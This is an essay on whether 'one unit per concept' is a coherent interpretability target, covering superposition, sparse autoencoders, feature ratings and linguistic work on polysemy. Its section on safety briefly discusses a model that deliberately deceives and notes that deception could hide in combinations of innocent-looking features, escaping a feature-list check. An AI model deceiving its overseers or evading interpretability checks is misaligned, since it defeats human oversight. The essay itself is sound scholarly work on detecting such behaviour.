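# Is monosemanticity a coherent target, given what linguistics knows about polysemy?

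## What "monosemantic" means for a network and what "polysemous" means for a word

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. A common first step is to look for parts of a network that each stand for one thing. Researchers call such a part monosemantic, and they call a part that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. In linguistics, a polysemous word is one with several related senses. Many linguists doubt that anyone can count those senses or draw clean boundaries between them. If they are right about words, it is reasonable to ask whether "stands for one thing" describes anything definite in a network. But the two sets of terms are less alike in meaning than they sound, so each needs its own definitions first.

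### Neurons and directions

A network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers made of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron's output is called its activation on that input.

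A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is any weighted combination of neurons. A direction along one axis corresponds to a single neuron, while a direction between axes can involve hundreds. Here, "unit" means the neuron or learned direction that someone is trying to interpret.

Neurons are the obvious units to start with, and some of them are easy to read. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) draws on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. It describes neurons for curves at a particular angle and a neuron for dog heads, but also neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

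The neuron may respond to something that cats and cars have in common. AISafety.info explains how to test this with the example of "sleekness". If the neuron tracked sleekness, the images that activate it strongly should also include snakes and ferrets, but they don't. Olah and colleagues also used a computer to generate images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and these contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtler shared property. This is good evidence against a shared property, but it can only rule out properties that somebody would recognise. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might examine a unit that tracks entropy, notice that its activation rises when a gas gets hotter and also when two gases mix, and call it polysemantic.

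Like the cat-and-car neuron, the dog-head neuron responds to things that look quite different. Earlier layers of InceptionV1 detect left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways, and the later neuron responds to either. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron "multifaceted" but still count it as a detector of one thing, because the different views all belong to a single underlying variable. The cat-and-car neuron has no such variable. So calling a neuron "polysemantic" already requires a judgement about which inputs belong together.

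Polysemantic neurons matter to researchers because they interfere with the next step, interpreting the connections between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that researchers can't consider separately.

### Superposition

InceptionV1 also contains a clue to how such neurons arise. One of its middle layers has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

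Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made the idea precise in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer is in superposition when it represents more variables than it has dimensions, with each variable as a direction. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Using more than $n$ directions causes interference, meaning that when one variable is active, variables with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

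Three variables in two dimensions are enough to show how this works. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be positive or negative, and must represent cat, car and snow. Spread the three directions evenly around a circle:

$$d_{\text{cat}} = (1,\,0), \quad d_{\text{car}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_{\text{snow}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

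A variable's reading is the dot product of the activation with that variable's direction. An image with only a cat gives the activation $(1, 0)$, and the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which correctly leaves only cat, at full strength. An image with a cat and a car gives $\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$, and the readings after ReLU are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $0$, which is the correct pair at half strength. An image with all three gives $(0, 0)$, so all three readings are $0$ and none of the variables is recovered.

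Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the variables occur together. If each appears independently in one image out of 20, then about 95% of the images that contain any of them contain just one, and the layer handles those without error. If each appears in half of all images, that figure falls to about 43%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence when they trained small networks to represent five variables in two dimensions. When the variables were always active, the network represented only the two most important. When each variable was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

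In the example, the first neuron takes the value $1$ for cat and $-\tfrac12$ for both car and snow. The second is zero for cat and takes opposite values for car and snow. Neither neuron stands for one thing, although the layer as a whole keeps the three variables reasonably well apart. This is how superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but an interpreter may still find units that each stand for one thing in directions that run between the axes.

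Polysemanticity is an observation about units, and superposition is one explanation of it among others, although people sometimes use the two terms as synonyms. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, two neurons can represent two variables along directions that are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both variables, but nothing is in superposition, since there is a dimension for each variable.

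*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a stranger case, a hypothetical network with one neuron that either fires or doesn't. The network must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different word. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training minimises loss, so it favours the polysemantic neuron. There is no superposition here either, because the layer does not distinguish A from B, and so no choice of direction would help an interpreter separate them. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to train networks without superposition, but found in practice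 that the neurons of such networks could still be polysemantic.

### Sparse autoencoders

That left the option of taking an ordinary network, superposition included, and searching its activations for better units. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

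$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the $i$-th direction in the dictionary, with length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is a number, zero or greater, for how strongly that direction is present. The SAE computes these strengths in one step,

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e (x - b) + b_e\big)_i ,$$

where training sets the weights $W_e$ and the offsets $b_e$. The quantity that training makes as small as possible, as Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, write it out, is

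$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) ,$$

with $\hat{x}$ for the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the directions in use, which pushes most strengths to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

The second term is needed because an activation usually has many possible decompositions. In the example of cat, car and snow, the three directions add up to zero, so anyone can add the same amount of all three to a decomposition without changing the activation. The image with a cat and a car is $1$ of cat plus $1$ of car, but it is equally $1.5$ of cat, $1.5$ of car and $0.5$ of snow. The strengths total $2$ in the first case and $3.5$ in the second, so the penalty selects the first. (The one-step formula only approximates this choice. If its weights are the three directions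 themselves it finds the right pair at half strength, as before. Bricken and colleagues preferred the simple formula to a more powerful search partly because they worried that the search might recover variables that the network itself has no way to access.)

Neither term in the SAE's training objective measures meaning. Suppose cats and cars often appeared together, and the dictionary had room for a fourth direction. A direction pointing at $\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$ would reconstruct their joint image as well as the separate cat and car directions do, with a total strength of $1$ instead of $2$. The training objective would then favour a "cat and car" unit. Whether the directions in an SAE's dictionary are monosemantic therefore has to be checked after training.

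Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and argued that the typical learned direction was much easier to interpret than the typical neuron.

Superposition is still a problem. Overlapping directions also produce spurious connections between the variables of one layer and those of the next. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe these connections as a central obstacle to explaining a network's behaviour in general, not just on one input at a time.

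The literature calls the learned directions "features", but confusingly uses the same word for two other things. DeepMind's *‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, a note by Lewis Smith, separates the three uses. A feature may be a property of the input, such as the fact that a text is in English. It may be whatever pattern of activity the network uses to represent that property. Or it may be an entry in an SAE's dictionary, which researchers hope will match the network's own pattern. Smith would call the dictionary entry a "latent" to avoid assuming that match. Most SAE papers still call the learned direction a "feature", which is harmless as long as the other two are called "a property of the input" and "a variable of the network". Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

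### Homonymy, polysemy and vagueness

Linguists classify variation in a word's meaning by how closely its uses are related. In homonymy the meanings are unrelated, as when "bank" means the side of a river or a place that keeps money. In polysemy a single word has distinct but related senses, as when "chicken" means the animal or its meat. In vagueness a word has one general meaning that leaves details open. A cousin may be male or female, on the mother's or father's side, but "cousin" does not have a separate sense for each.

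"Vagueness" has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity*, a textbook chapter, uses the word only for terms with no sharp cut-off, such as "tall", and uses "indeterminacy" for "cousin".

Polysemy is far more common than homonymy. Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, report estimates by Jennifer Rodd and colleagues that about 7% of English words are homonymous and about 84% are polysemous. Some words are both, such as "slip", which has more than one dictionary entry and many senses.

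Percentages like these are less certain than they look, because someone has to decide which uses are related. In *The Advantages and Disadvantages of Semantic Ambiguity*, Rodd, Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson (2000) used a dictionary to decide: they counted separate entries for one spelling as unrelated meanings, and divisions within an entry as senses. They add that the distinction is easy to state but hard to apply consistently. Etymology doesn't settle which uses are related either. "Flour" and "flower" began as a single word, as Trott and Bergen point out, but English speakers now treat them as two. Some linguists conclude that homonymy, polysemy and vagueness lie on one continuum, and the tests meant to separate polysemy from vagueness often give conflicting results.

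Still, even if related and unrelated meanings lie on a continuum, the two ends can affect word recognition very differently. Rodd and colleagues timed people as they judged whether a string of letters, or a sound, was a real word. People responded faster to words with many related senses than to words with few. They responded more slowly to words with several unrelated meanings, although that effect was statistically reliable only for spoken words.

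### From units to words

"Polysemantic" describes a unit in a network and "polysemous" describes a word, a distinction Minegishi and colleagues make explicitly. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean is polysemantic, though no ambiguous word is involved. The word "space" is polysemous because it can mean the place where astronauts go or the gap between two teeth. A network could have a separate unit for each meaning, and both units would be monosemantic.

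Even a word with only one sense can involve more than one concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of "Socrates" in the old syllogism about mortality. A network processing the name might be responding to the word itself, to the fact that it names a person, to its position as the subject of a premise, or to its role in a pattern of reasoning.

Despite the similar names, polysemantic units are also more like homonyms than polysemous words, because interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to *unrelated* things. Polysemy, where a word's senses are distinct but related, has no settled counterpart in networks. The "multifaceted" dog-head neuron perhaps comes closest, and researchers count it as a success. So the cat-and-car neuron resembles the 7% of words that are homonyms, while most of what linguists find difficult about meaning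 concerns the 84% that are polysemous.

Any argument from words to units, or from units to words, therefore needs a premise linking the two. Even if nobody can say how many senses "twist" has, we can't conclude that nobody can say how many concepts a network's units stand for unless those units divide up meaning the way word senses do. Likewise, an SAE with separate features for two uses of "space" is evidence about the English word only if its features track the distinctions that speakers make. Such links may well exist, since language models learn from text and Minegishi and colleagues suggest that polysemous words may be one cause of polysemantic activations, but they have to be argued for case by case.

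The two fields share the problem of how to count meanings. Cat faces and car fronts are an easy case, because no one can find anything that unites them. Elhage and colleagues treat cat and car as two features and "cat+car" as a mixture, but they had trouble saying why. They settled on defining a feature as a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition that is by their own account slightly circular. Zhang and Wang call a feature monosemantic if it activates on a single coherent concept, and they add that the evidence for this depends on how finely one divides concepts. Neither definition gives a way to decide whether a unit that responds both to chickens in the yard and to chicken on the plate stands for one concept or two.

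## The case for seeking one unit per concept

Researchers who want each unit to stand for one concept make their case without first trying to settle examples like "chicken". Elhage and colleagues thought it would be a mistake to commit to a definition of "feature" too early. They and their successors argue for such units by pointing to what people could do with them, and to evidence that SAE features come closer to the goal than neurons do.

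### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* opens with an "ideal" classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each neuron in this imaginary network fires only when one particular visual property is present, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. A list of the neurons would be enough to show what the network could detect.

Neural networks are hard to survey because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Even a layer of 100 neurons that could each only be on or off would have about $10^{30}$ states. But if each neuron had a meaning that didn't depend on the others' activity, 100 descriptions would be enough to interpret every state. Elhage and colleagues call this property decomposability, and compare it to the way a programmer understands a computer's memory as a set of separate variables.

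Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features for safety reasons. A developer who wants to show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone can test only a sample of the inputs it might meet, and may not know which ones to try. With a complete list, the developer could make claims about *every* feature, and so begin to rule out whole classes of mechanism. The list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Elhage and colleagues present this as the most promising path they could see, not as a finished method.

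Polysemantic neurons make such a list useless, since nobody can judge whether a neuron that responds to both deceit and Korean text is safe. Superposition also undermines the simpler check of whether the activation on a new input points in a similar direction to activations on known examples of deception, because the similarity may come from interference alone. For these reasons Elhage and colleagues treat listing the features and "solving superposition" as the same problem. They considered building models without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, and combining the two approaches.

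The target in this form depends less on human concepts than its name suggests. Elhage and colleagues wanted to allow for features that people don't understand, such as a chemical structure that the protein-folding system AlphaFold might discover before any chemist does. They wanted one unit for each variable that the network itself uses.

### The evidence from ratings

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues started with a few SAE features that a program could check. One responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An SAE trained on a second network with different initial random weights produced almost the same feature.

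Features that are easy to check may not be typical, so Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Many neurons look monosemantic to someone who reads only the examples that activate them most, so the team divided each unit's activations into bands, from weak to strong, and Jermyn scored 412 bands from 162 units. Each band could earn up to 14 points, based on his confidence in a description of the unit, how well that description fit the activating text and the words that the unit makes more likely, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about what the unit represented.

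The team then automated the procedure. Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each unit from examples, then used only that description to predict how strongly the unit would respond to new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for features than for neurons. In a further test, Claude judged from the description whether the unit promotes a given token. It averaged 74% accuracy for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

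These results make a good case that features are easier to interpret than neurons. Features scored much higher than neurons with human raters, and they also did better in the automated tests. A control experiment suggests that the text alone doesn't account for the result. When the team shuffled the network's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled network, many of the resulting features were for single tokens, and the team could make no sense of others.

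The scores are weaker evidence that each feature stands for one concept. There was only one human rater, and the analysis left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they never or almost never fired. More importantly, the rubric measures whether one description fits a feature. Specificity is worth only 3 of the 14 points, so a feature with a vague but consistent description could score 11, well above the 8 the team regarded as "quite interpretable".

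The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. To measure specificity, they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). They tested four features chosen for being easy to describe, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Text that strongly activated a feature matched its description very well, while text that weakly activated it matched less well. For example, the bridge feature responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

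They also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and again found the features significantly easier to explain. Most of the features sampled did not simply duplicate a neuron, since for 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

Some of the best evidence in the paper comes from following a single feature across very different inputs. One feature fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it is not just a typo detector. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function. When the team forced the feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug. "Error in code" explains both what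 activates the feature and what it does, and no property of the spelling or the programming language explains either.

The results gave less support to the hope of a complete list. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A dictionary was likely to include a concept only if it appeared often enough in the text. The team estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

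A model may be able to represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, it might pick out New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". This is a problem for safety checks that rely on a list of features. A list with no feature for deception wouldn't show that the model can't represent deception, because a combination of innocent-looking features might represent it.

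### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic has kept features as its basic units of analysis. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses a relative of the SAE to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers, but it often groups related features by hand before describing a mechanism. When Templeton and colleagues reissued their paper in May 2026, they added an abstract saying that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to tell whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

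Other laboratories have moved further from SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it would give them lower priority, after simpler classifiers did better at spotting harmful intent in users' requests. OpenAI returned to the idea of building a more readable network from the start. Its paper *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025) describes small language models trained with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. The laboratories disagree mainly about how to get monosemantic units and how much they help in practice, which does not amount to rejecting them.

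Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, still describe their results as monosemantic. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on a model that turns sentences into vectors for search. Yet their examples include a feature for "Ajax", which they label polysemantic, that responds to the football club, a British warship and the Greek hero. Another feature, which they list among the successes, is labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities" and responds to translation software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont, which seem to share only some letters. A language model wrote the labels after checking that the examples had a common thread, and shared spelling evidently passed that check.

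### A direction for each sense

A linguist might expect to find the "Ajax" feature, since a network that processes language has to handle words with several meanings. Defenders of monosemanticity reply that an ambiguous word is no obstacle as long as the network represents each sense with its own direction. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "die", which is a verb in English and an article in German, and suggest that the early layers of a language model may serve to distinguish such readings.

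But even a feature for a single word can mix meanings. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, Scott Alexander's guide for general readers to the 2023 paper, describes a feature that responds to the word "God". When it is active, the model is more likely to continue with "bless" or "forbid", but also with "-zilla". The feature is unusually clean judged by its inputs, but its outputs relate to both a deity and a film monster. Alexander guesses that a larger dictionary would separate the two meanings, a process known as feature splitting.

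The mathematics behind the reply is older than SAEs. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which represent each word by a single vector that a program learns from the company the word keeps. "Tie" gets one vector, although it can mean an article of clothing or a drawn match. Imagine that someone went through the whole corpus, replaced every "tie" with either "tie1" or "tie2" according to its sense, and then learned a vector for each. Under the authors' model of how text arises, the original vector is approximately

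$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{tie1}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{tie2}} ,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of times the two senses occur. If 700 of 1,000 uses are about clothing, the vector is 70% clothing and 30% drawn match.

The reason is that, in their model, a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of the contexts in which it appears. If 70% of those contexts are about clothing, the average is 70% of the clothing average plus 30% of the average of the remaining contexts.

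This makes "tie" a case of superposition, with the senses as the stored variables. But the equation alone doesn't reveal the senses, since a word's vector, like an activation, has many possible decompositions. Arora and colleagues solved this by decomposing all the words together:

$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w .$$

Here the $A_j$ are $m$ directions shared by the whole vocabulary, $\eta_w$ is an error term, and at most $k$ of the weights $\alpha_{w,j}$ can be nonzero for any word. This is sparse coding, the same kind of problem that an SAE solves approximately. Since there are far fewer directions than words, each direction contributes to the vectors of many words. The clothing direction, for example, contributes to "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie".

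They worked with 300-dimensional vectors from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens, and settled on about 2,000 directions, which they call "atoms of discourse", with at most five per word. To choose these directions, they ran the procedure repeatedly from different random starting points and merged the duplicates, which left about as many directions as a single run. That stability is some evidence that the directions reflect the data rather than a particular starting point.

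To test the equation, they created artificial ambiguous words by merging random pairs of real ones, then compared the vector the equation predicted with the one training produced. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. It stayed above 0.7 even when they merged about 90% of the vocabulary. However, two words picked at random almost always have unrelated meanings, so the experiment tests homonymy and provides little evidence about the related senses that most ambiguous words have.

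A second test, the "police lineup", used 200 real words with 704 senses listed in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. Eight related words stood for each sense. Given a word such as "bat", the method had to pick out its senses from a list of 20 that also included senses of other words. When it chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who had used English as a second language for seven to ten years did about as well.

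This is an impressive result for a method that uses no sentences once it has the word vectors, but it doesn't show that the atoms are senses. Arora and colleagues say that 2,000 atoms are too coarse for that, as WordNet has far more senses, so their scoring in the lineup used the original word vector alongside the atoms. They also chose the limit of five atoms per word rather than finding it in the data. For "tie", the five atoms are clothing, sports seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. They regard the last as a mistake, and two of the others are about sport. For "spring", one atom is about flowers and another about warm, humid weather, although a dictionary would probably put both under the season.

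The equation has a deeper limit, which is that it holds for any division of a word's uses, not only a division into senses. If the uses of "tie" are divided into those printed on odd pages and those printed on even pages, the word's vector is still the weighted average of the two. The method's power comes from its second step, which makes different words share directions and so finds topics that recur across the vocabulary. This step gives two senses different directions when they belong to different topics, as with clothing and football, but it has little to separate them with when they usually occur in the same conversations. The reply to linguistics therefore works well for homonyms, but for polysemous words it depends on how closely senses follow topics.

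### Fodor's atoms and Ruhl's single meanings

Some philosophers and linguists have argued on independent grounds that meanings are unitary and countable. The best-known is Jerry Fodor, whose *Concepts* (1998) defends atomism, the view that most concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure. On this view, the concept of a doorknob does not contain the concepts of a door and a handle, and it is about doorknobs because of a lawlike connection to doorknobs in the world.

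Fodor's main argument concerns how concepts combine. Many psychologists identify a concept with a prototype, a summary of its typical members. But a goldfish is a typical pet fish without being a typical pet or a typical fish, so no one could work out the prototype of "pet fish" from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". People understand the phrase anyway. Fodor concluded that "pet" and "fish" must each contribute the same thing to every thought that contains them. He and Ernie Lepore applied this to word meanings in "The Emptiness of the Lexicon" (1998), arguing that a mental dictionary's entry for "dog" needs to contain little more than the fact that the word refers to dogs.

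Fodor even denied that polysemy exists. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had distinguished the sense of "keep" in "keep the money" from its sense in "keep the crowd happy". Fodor answered that "keep" means the same in both, and that the difference comes from the rest of the sentence.

If a network's representations worked like Fodor's concepts, it would make sense to search for monosemantic units. There would be a definite number of concepts, and each would mean the same thing whatever else was active, which Elhage and colleagues call decomposability. But Fodor's atomism is a theory about minds, and gives no reason to expect this of a network. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks could at best implement a system of structured symbols, and an implementation can spread one symbol across many directions.

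Fodor's atoms also differ in size from SAE features. His are roughly as large as word meanings, while SAEs also produce features for things like "the" in mathematical prose. Atomism also doesn't predict the geometry that Templeton and colleagues found, in which the features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature are for places like Alcatraz. Fodor could accept that geometry as a fact about how the model stores its concepts, but he would deny that it contributes to what they mean.

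Charles Ruhl's *On Monosemy* (1989) proposes that linguists begin by assuming that a word has one meaning, and accept several only after a serious search for a single one has failed. Dictionaries list dozens of senses for a verb such as "bear", as in bearing a burden, a child, fruit or a grudge. Ruhl thought that most of this variety comes from the surrounding words and the situation, and that the verb itself contributes one meaning, perhaps too abstract to put into words.

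Ruhl's view fits poorly with giving each sense of "tie" its own direction, because it would favour one unit for "bear" in all its uses, with other units supplying the context. If an SAE produced separate features for bearing children and bearing grudges, he could say that they represent the contexts and not the verb. It is still sensible, as his proposal suggests, to look hard for a common description before calling a unit polysemantic. But if the common meaning can't be put into words, neither Jermyn nor Claude could have written it down, and a perfectly monosemantic unit would have scored 0.

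The linguist Dirk Geeraerts's "Classical Definability and the Monosemic Bias" (1994) criticised Ruhl's starting assumption. A definition should cover the things a word applies to and exclude the things it doesn't. Making a definition more abstract helps it cover the word's uses but tends to make it worse at excluding other things. "Have some relation to" may cover every use of "bear", but it also covers "own" and "resemble".

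The same standard rules out "sleekness" as a description of the cat-and-car neuron, since it also covers snakes and ferrets.

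## The case that the target assumes too atomistic a view of meaning

Geeraerts's complaint about Ruhl was that anyone can give a word a single meaning by making that meaning vague enough. Critics of monosemanticity have a related worry about the units in a network: whether a unit stands for one thing or several seems to depend on how the person examining it divides up the world. Their argument, put together from several authors, runs as follows:

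1. A unit is monosemantic only if it stands for exactly one concept.
2. A unit can stand for exactly one concept only if something settles where one concept ends and the next begins.
3. Nothing settles this in general. People can split most concepts into narrower ones or merge them into broader ones, and no division is the natural one.
4. What a unit stands for also depends on the units it works with, so it may have no meaning that anyone could state for it alone.
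5. Therefore, "stands for one concept" does not name a definite property that a unit has or lacks by itself.

### Incoherent, underspecified or false

This conclusion could mean that the target is incoherent, underspecified, or false of real networks. It is incoherent if nothing could satisfy it, like a request for the largest prime number. It is underspecified if many incompatible things could satisfy it, like a request to count the objects in a room without saying whether a chair is one object or a seat and four legs. It is false of real networks if the idea makes sense but networks don't work that way. Researchers should abandon an incoherent target, but they can repair an underspecified one by adding detail, and only experiments can show that a target is false.

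The target is coherent for a fixed list of concepts. Suppose a small network has one neuron that fires for red pixels and another that fires for blue ones. If the list contains just "red" and "blue", each neuron stands for one item, but if it has separate entries for crimson and scarlet, the red neuron stands for at least two. Zhang and Wang's formal definition applies only once someone has fixed the list and its level of detail. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) also calls the target "underspecified", though its reason is that researchers use several criteria for it and a unit can pass one while failing another.

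### Smith's monosemanticity assumption

Lewis Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives the fullest version of the objection. Smith was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but was giving a personal view. Researchers who use SAEs usually acknowledge assuming that networks represent variables as directions (the "linear representation hypothesis") and that layers store them in superposition. Smith argues that much of their work also relies on a "monosemanticity assumption", that each direction stands for something people can interpret in isolation.

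Either assumption could be true without the other. A network might store all its variables as directions even if many of them made no sense to anyone, or its variables might all be easy to interpret but stored in a more complicated form. Finding many directions in a network is therefore not enough to show that each has a single meaning.

Smith also distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store some or many variables as directions, from a strong form, that they store all or nearly all variables this way. The evidence for the weak form is good, but the strong form is speculative. Only the strong form, combined with the monosemanticity assumption, implies that a long enough list of features would describe everything a network computes. Elhage and colleagues hope to check a complete list of features for dangerous ones, which requires both the strong form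 and the monosemanticity assumption.

Part of the essay uses an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett against the strong form. We might explain someone's choice of chess move by saying that they consult a mental picture of the board. But they still have to choose a move on the mental board, which is much the same problem. Eventually, some process must do the job without consulting another representation. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong, and that this regress was probably fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity. This is close to a charge of incoherence, but the argument refutes only the idea that units with meanings explain everything a network can do, so individual units could still have one meaning each.

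### Dogs, greyhounds and gates

Smith questions the idea of "one meaning" itself, first by asking what makes a concept simple. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of many breeds. "Greyhound" might be simple too, in which case it is unclear whether a network should give greyhounds their own feature or treat them as a variation on the dog feature. The example supports the charge of underspecification, because the right feature depends on whether someone wants a list of species or a list of breeds.

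Smith then asks whether English has any monosemantic words. By dictionary standards, it does. The estimates that Trott and Bergen report imply that at least 9% of English words are neither homonymous nor polysemous. "Dog" is not one of them, since it can mean the species or only its males. But even if every word had several senses, a unit could still represent just one of them. The question matters more for labels, because researchers describe features in English, and a one-word label is as ambiguous as the word itself.

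A similar argument concerns the word "gate", which English speakers use both for gates that people walk through and for gates that cars drive through. People whose language had a separate word for each, the argument goes, would find the English word polysemous, and would likewise call a unit that responded to both kinds of gate polysemantic. Whether a unit counts as monosemantic would then depend on the vocabulary of the person judging it.

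The inference from having two words to hearing two senses is weak. French has different words for a male and a female cousin, but French speakers who learn English can still see that "cousin" is general and not ambiguous. The argument is stronger against definitions that mention human concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and changing those activations affects behaviour associated with both. Pedestrian gates and vehicle gates are distinct concepts for anyone who has both, and so are greyhounds and poodles, or sleeping and running greyhounds. Taken literally, the definition could apply to almost any unit that generalises, which is probably the best case for calling the target incoherent. Researchers can avoid this by requiring the concepts to be *unrelated*, as they usually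 do, but then they have to say how distant two concepts must be, so the target is underspecified again.

### Who decides: the judge or the network

In the gate argument, two people with different vocabularies examine the same unit and reach different verdicts, so the verdict is relative to the judge. It can also be relative to the network. Suppose the later layers of an ordinary image classifier process all gates the same way, while a network for designing driveways represents the two kinds separately. A unit that responds to every gate would match one variable in the classifier and combine two in the driveway network, whatever language the researchers spoke.

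Monosemanticity can depend on the network without threatening the target, since two networks may work differently. The target has a serious problem, though, if monosemanticity is supposed to be a fact about the unit but depends on who is judging it.

Smith's example of coloured shapes shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a network represents circles, triangles and squares, each of which can be red, blue or green. An interpreter could list six features, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination. "Red" and "red square" each seem to be one thing, so asking for monosemantic features doesn't settle which list to prefer.

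The SAE's training objective penalises total feature strength, so it favours the nine-feature dictionary for the same reason that it could favour a "cat and car" unit. If the network represents a red square by adding a "red" and a "square" direction of length 1 at right angles, the six-feature dictionary needs a total strength of $2$ to reconstruct it, while the nine-feature dictionary needs only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.4$. Smith compares dictionaries like the nine-feature one to the number system invented by Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who gives every number its own name and can't see why this defeats the purpose of a number system.

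Apollo Research argues in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that the answer depends on what later layers do. If they read colour and shape separately, the network's variables are the six colour and shape features, and the nine features describe the activations but not the network. Nobody can discover this from one layer's activations alone. "One concept per feature" is underspecified, because both lists satisfy it. If a researcher instead specifies "one of the network's own variables per feature", the claim that an SAE has found those variables may be false.

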